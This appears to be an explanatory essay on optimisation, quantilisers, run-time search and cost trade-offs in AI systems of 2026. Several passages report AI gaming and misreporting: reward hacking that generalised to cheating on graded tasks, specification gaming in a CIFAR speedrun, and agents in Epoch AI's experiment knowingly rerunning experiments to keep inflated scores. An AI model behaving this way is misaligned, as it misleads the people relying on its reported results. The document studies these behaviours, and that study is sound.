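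A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, a small training step of size η changes the average level of a trait *z* by

$$\Delta \bar z \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, A)$$

where *A* is the advantage of each answer. Suppose 20% of answers contain a flattering remark and happen to be better in other ways, with an average advantage of 0.4, while the rest average −0.1. The covariance is 0.08, so a step of size 0.1 raises the share of flattering answers from 20% to about 20.8%. In a toy policy, the equation closely tracked traits that the reward function never mentioned. A trait that no available action displayed could not rise at all, which supports Millidge's view that a policy stays near its data, provided that the data include its own attempts.

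Behaviour outside the training environments is much harder to predict. A reader of the Conjecture post asked why scaling laws measured on familiar data should apply to unfamiliar data, when nobody can list all the ways data might be unfamiliar. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments that show the difficulty. In 2025, Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly flawed environments that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but still refused ordinary harmful requests, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

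Both models had learned to do something wrong on a narrow set of tasks, but one went on to behave badly in general, while the other did so mostly in situations that looked graded. Whether a situation is "near the data" therefore depends on which features the network has learned to detect, and developers may not know those in advance.

### The textbook and new mathematics

Open problems in mathematics can test the claim about the textbook from 2100, because their solutions are not in the training text. By 2026, AI systems had produced new mathematical results. For example, AlphaEvolve helped find a tighter limit on how fast the work needed to multiply matrices must grow with their size.

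AlphaEvolve relied heavily on search to reach that result, proposing and scoring programs over many rounds rather than taking a text predictor's most likely continuation.

The balance between the trained network and run-time search is different in AlphaProof. Its shortest searches solved more than half as many past Olympiad problems as its longest run-time training did, because training on proofs from earlier searches had already improved the network. A finished proof doesn't record how many failed attempts came before it, so readers can't tell from the proof alone how much search contributed to finding it.

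These results refute a broad reading of Millidge's claim, that systems built from language models can't go beyond what people have written. They don't refute the original claim, which concerned a model trained only to predict text. Checking supplies information that the text lacked, so a search can find a long proof that the model would almost never write in a single attempt.

A textbook on alignment has no such checker. A program could generate thousands of drafts and keep the one that experts or a reward model rated highest, but this would select for drafts that look convincing. Progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that search can find solutions that aren't in the data, but weaker evidence that it can find solutions nobody knows how to check.

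### Quantilisers

*Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (Jessica Taylor, 2016) proposes a way to limit the harm from optimising a faulty score. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful human would take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in the same proportions as the trusted distribution. With *q* = 1%, it picks from the best-scoring 1% of that distribution, whereas a maximiser always takes the highest-scoring action.

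The guarantee follows in one line. Let γ(*y*) be the trusted probability of action *y*, and *S* the top fraction. The quantiliser gives each action in *S* the probability γ(*y*)/*q*, and all others zero. Let *c*(*y*) be the harm an action does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] = \sum_{y\in S}\frac{\gamma(y)}{q}\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{y}\gamma(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

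The inequality holds because the second sum includes every action in the first, plus others whose harm is at least zero. Suppose one trusted action in 10,000 is disastrous and the faulty score ranks it first. A maximiser that considers every action will always choose it, while a quantiliser with *q* = 1% will choose it 1% of the time.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely. Expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most *n*, the same limit as for a quantiliser with *q* = 1/*n*. When individual answers are very unlikely, the two compare as follows:

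| | Quantiliser, *q* = 1% | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the increase in expected harm | 100 times | 100 times |
| Average rank of the answer | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 4.61 nats | 3.62 nats |

The quantiliser gets slightly better scores for the same limit on harm, but has a larger KL divergence. A system that draws answers until one passes a fixed score is a quantiliser if that score marks the top fraction *q*. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random answer from the top fraction of a batch, which approximates a quantiliser.

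This also qualifies Millidge's claim that direct optimisers can depart arbitrarily from past behaviour. Best-of-n is a direct optimiser, but because it draws its candidates from the base policy, it can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is under that policy, and this limit grows only in proportion to computation. The limit is much looser when a program selects several times within one answer. Choosing the best of four candidates for each of five blocks takes as much generation as four whole answers, but can make an answer up to 4⁵ = 1,024 times as likely instead of 4 times. An agent that quantilises each of ten successive actions at *q* = 0.1 could in the worst case multiply expected harm by ten billion. Quantilising whole plans at *q* = 0.1 limits the factor to 10, but requires the agent to score complete plans before it acts.

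A quantiliser's guarantee depends on how safe its trusted base distribution is. If 5% of the base policy's actions are harmful, a quantiliser with *q* = 5% may choose only harmful actions. A language model trained to imitate careful people might be a reasonable base, but a checkpoint that breaks promises when it predicts the grader will approve would not be.

The limit applies to good answers as much as to bad ones. If the trusted distribution contains a brilliant solution once in a billion draws, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% will return it at most once in ten million draws. Making it likely would require a *q* of about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow almost any harm.

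## Where do the systems of 2026 sit between imitation and maximisation?

Most AI systems of 2026 lie between a pure imitator, which reproduces its data, and a pure maximiser, which takes whatever action scores highest. They are hard to place on a single scale, because two systems that give the same answers by different methods can react differently when the score changes. Developers of commercial products disclose the price of run-time computation and some of the gains from it, but seldom how the system uses it.

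### The two ends

A pure imitator produces each answer with the probability its training data imply. If 30% of the essays that open in a certain way contain an arithmetic mistake, so will 30% of its continuations of that opening. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models in roughly these terms and called them simulators. Given the opening of a chess game between beginners, a good simulator continues with beginners' moves, even if it could continue a grandmaster's game equally well. It can write a ruthless schemer, but the schemer's goal belongs to the character, which changes with the prompt.

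AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the standard example of a pure maximiser. At each step *t* it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. It chooses the action that maximises expected total reward up to a final step *m*:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

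The last sum covers every computer program *q* that would produce all the percepts so far, followed by the imagined ones. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so a 10-bit explanation of the world counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. With ten possible actions and ten possible percepts per step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing 10²⁰ futures. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because some programs never finish and no general method can tell which ones.

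The reward-tilted policy gives one scale between imitation and maximisation, with β setting the position. Suppose the base policy gives a careful answer, with reward 1, 10% of the time and a hasty one, with reward 0, 90% of the time. When β is very large, the tilted policy still gives the careful answer about 10% of the time. That share rises to 23% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.2, and it approaches 100% as β approaches zero.

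But best-of-27 also gives the careful answer 94% of the time. If the developer reverses the rewards, best-of-27 will give the hasty answer almost every time, starting with the next query, while a policy trained to the 94% mark will keep giving the careful answer. A system's position on the line therefore shows what it answers but not how it arrives at the answer.

### Four questions

Four questions separate these systems better than one scale does:

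1. What proposes the candidates?
2. Does the system consult an explicit score at run time?
3. How many candidates or steps does it use for each decision?
4. If the score changes, does behaviour change without retraining? This is the devaluation test from animal learning.

| System | What proposes | Explicit score at run time | Candidates or steps | New score changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
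| Base language model | Next-token predictions | No | One pass per token | No |
| Chat model tuned on preferences | Tuned predictions | No, only in training | One pass per token | No |
| Reasoning model | Tuned predictions, in a written chain | Not usually, though the model may judge its own steps | Hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens | No, unless the prompt states the new goal |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Base policy | Yes | *n* whole answers | Yes, among the answers drawn |
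| Coding agent that runs tests and retries | Tuned model | Yes, when it runs the tests | As many attempts as the agent or its program allows | Usually, if the agent acts on the results |
| Evolutionary program search, such as AlphaEvolve | Language model that edits earlier programs | Yes | Many programs over many rounds | Yes |
| Chess engine | Legal moves, often ranked by a policy network | Yes, a position evaluation | Hundreds of positions to many millions | Yes, once someone replaces the evaluation |

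The learned policy and the search within one system can favour different actions. If a programmer reverses the sign of Leela's evaluation to make it lose on purpose, the next search will look for losing moves. But the policy network will still propose strong moves first, so the search will waste many visits before it finds the blunders.

### When the score is a test suite

Coding agents are the hardest systems to place. In best-of-n, an outside program scores the samples and returns the highest-scoring one. A coding agent, by contrast, usually chooses when to run the tests, reads the results as text, and then edits the code, tries something else or stops.

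The agent is amortised within each forward pass, because a failed test is new text in its input and the same learned function maps that text to the next token. It is a direct optimiser over the whole task, because it produces candidates until one passes. Suppose the owner of some software changes its tests so that dates must start with the year. The agent has the same weights and instructions, but its first attempt now fails and its final code is different. The devaluation test therefore gives "no" for the network alone and "yes" for the network together with its computer.

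Feedback also makes retrying more likely to succeed than independent sampling. If each attempt has a 40% chance of passing, at least one of three independent attempts passes 78% of the time. If reading the first failure raises the chance to 60% for the second and third attempts, the overall success rate rises to 90%.

The rule for when to test may also be amortised. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra tends to test code thoroughly before finishing a task, sometimes more broadly than a small change needs. The guide suggests prompts that reduce this testing. The testing looks like a learned habit of searching that a prompt can adjust. If the surrounding program instead keeps the task open until every test passes, the stopping rule no longer depends on the model.

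An agent can also tamper with its own scoring. Best-of-n can't rewrite its reward model, but an agent with access to the test files could weaken a test instead of fixing the code. Even without touching the files, it may raise the score in ways the designers didn't intend, which is called specification gaming. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable made real improvements. The paper also attributes part of the measured speedup to gaming, some of it knowing and some not, and people had to regrade the solution to separate the gaming from the real improvements. The table's "yes" for a coding agent therefore means that the agent responds to the score, not necessarily that it does what the score was meant to measure.

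The o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour when they learned what a grader prefers, even though they had no explicit score to consult, so a yes to the fourth question does not prove that a system is using search.

Other systems keep training while they work, so "without retraining" no longer has a clear meaning. AlphaProof did this on variants of a single problem, where it could learn from the ones it solved. With only a pass/fail score on one hard problem, such a system has nothing to learn from until it succeeds. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* avoids this problem by turning feedback on failed attempts into changes to the weights. Each attempt is then both a search candidate and a training example. This is amortised learning inside a direct optimiser, because a new test suite would change the feedback and therefore the policy.

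### Reasoning effort and its price

The most common control over run-time computation is a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, do not accept "none". The setting guides how much the model reasons, but within each level the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks.

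A chain may take a few hundred tokens or tens of thousands. Developers pay for these tokens as output but cannot read them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra's price as $40 per million output tokens, so a chain of 25,000 tokens costs a dollar.

Few published results isolate how much a single model gains from more effort. The clearest are for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* reports that at medium effort it matched the best score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on a software benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens, and at high effort it scored 4.3 points higher than Sonnet with 48% fewer. Opus 4.5 therefore used about 2.2 times as many tokens at high effort as at medium effort to gain 4.3 points.

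More effort can also lower a score. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 did worse at maximum effort on two coding measures. Cheng-Yuan Lee, who develops the benchmark FrontierCode, said this was expected when graders also check that a model changed no more code than necessary, because Opus 5 tends to rewrite surrounding code at high effort. Some users may still find the extra changes useful.

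Anthropic's advice to customers reflects the same limit. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the company suggests Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and its larger model, Fable 5.2, for harder ones.

A model's price per task reflects both how long it reasons and how good or cheap its network is. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives results from the Intelligence Index, a set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, with each model at its highest effort. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at $4.00 per task. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01, while GPT-6 Astra from September got the same score at $6.24. Most of Sol's saving over GPT-6 Astra comes from its price per token, which is a fifth of the older model's.

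The 20% cut in token prices alone would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's cost per task from $6.24 to $4.99. Cheaper reuse of earlier input and shorter answers probably account for the rest of the drop. OpenAI had already trained the model to finish tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries, which moves some of the work from run time into the weights.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output token prices as OpenAI's for Astra, so most of the twentyfold difference in cost must come from the number of tokens. The comparison is not exact, because Astra ran at the second-highest effort and Fable at its maximum, and Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and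 Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

Anthropic's fast mode doubles Fable 5.2's token prices and generates tokens at up to 2.5 times the speed, but it adds no search.

### Parallel modes and teams of agents

Some products run several lines of reasoning at once. The Decoder describes a setup for Opus 4.5, close to best-of-n, that explored several solutions in parallel and picked the best. The model outscored every human candidate on Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers when it used this setup, and tied with the best of them without it.

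Google says its Deep Think mode generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers (9to5Google, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think rolling out now for Google AI Ultra*). Google used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use these longer reasoning paths, so the search is partly a trained skill, as it was for the SPIRAL models that learned to combine their own attempts. Doshi (2025) reported in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* that a later version scored 41.0% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

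OpenAI's "pro" mode is harder to classify. OpenAI says only that the model does more work to improve reliability and returns a single final answer. Customers pay for all the tokens at the model's usual rate. Its guide doesn't disclose whether the extra work is parallel answers, one longer chain or repeated checking, or what selects the final answer. A bill for 40,000 tokens could therefore cover one chain of 40,000 or the best of eight chains of 5,000. The bill narrows the possible answers to the third question but doesn't help with the second.

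Teams of agents are another way to add run-time computation. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a feature in which one model coordinates several subagents in parallel and combines their results. OpenAI recommends it for tasks that divide cleanly into independent parts. If a thousand agents each write a different part of a program, they are dividing the work, which involves search only if something also compares alternative versions of a part.

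TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a working operating system. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that a similar team translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, nearly nine times as long. The speedup could come from a better model, better coordination or more computation, and Anthropic's product page gives no token count for such runs.

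### Epoch AI's rediscovery experiment

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. The experiment bears on how far run-time search can make up for knowledge missing from the weights.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives each attempt a single number, which doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong. SDPO also uses feedback from the failed attempt, such as an error message. A copy of the model is given this message and serves as the teacher, and training moves the model's own predictions towards the teacher's, token by token. If the error is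 a misspelt variable, the teacher will give the correct name a higher probability at that point.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and asked them to beat SDPO, a strong existing method, without internet access. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when both had similar training time. The figure rises to 35% if we ignore that Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

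Both agents reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckier results, although their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. They were using best-of-n selection on runs that differed mostly by noise. If the scores of ten runs of the same method vary at random along a bell curve, the best is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

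Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original result. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, and it also searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Fable tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly.

The simplest reading is that search can't select an idea that the policy almost never proposes. Suppose the system runs 100 experiments, each testing one proposal. If the policy proposes the right method once in 10,000 times, there is a 1% chance that at least one experiment will test it. If the weights encode the method well enough for the policy to propose it once in 20 times, the chance is over 99%. Knowledge in the weights is more useful here than a great deal of run-time computation.

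Several things confound this reading. The newer models differ from the older ones in general ability as well as in what they remember, so Astra might have done better even without having seen the paper. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, which supplied the knowledge at run time without changing the weights. It still fell short of the published result, so carrying out the idea was also a bottleneck. The human result was selected too, since SDPO is a published success out of many research projects, whereas the agents had to succeed on a task that someone else chose. Finally, the evidence comes from only one method.

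Agents have done better on tasks that return an accurate score quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, which trains a model at run time on a single problem. On one graphics-card programming task, TTT-Discover's code was more than 15% better than the best human versions. The experts who set the task judged its strategy to be similar to the best human ones, but better executed.

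Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a contest in which AI models without internet access each tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, which differed in the experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of the models produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.
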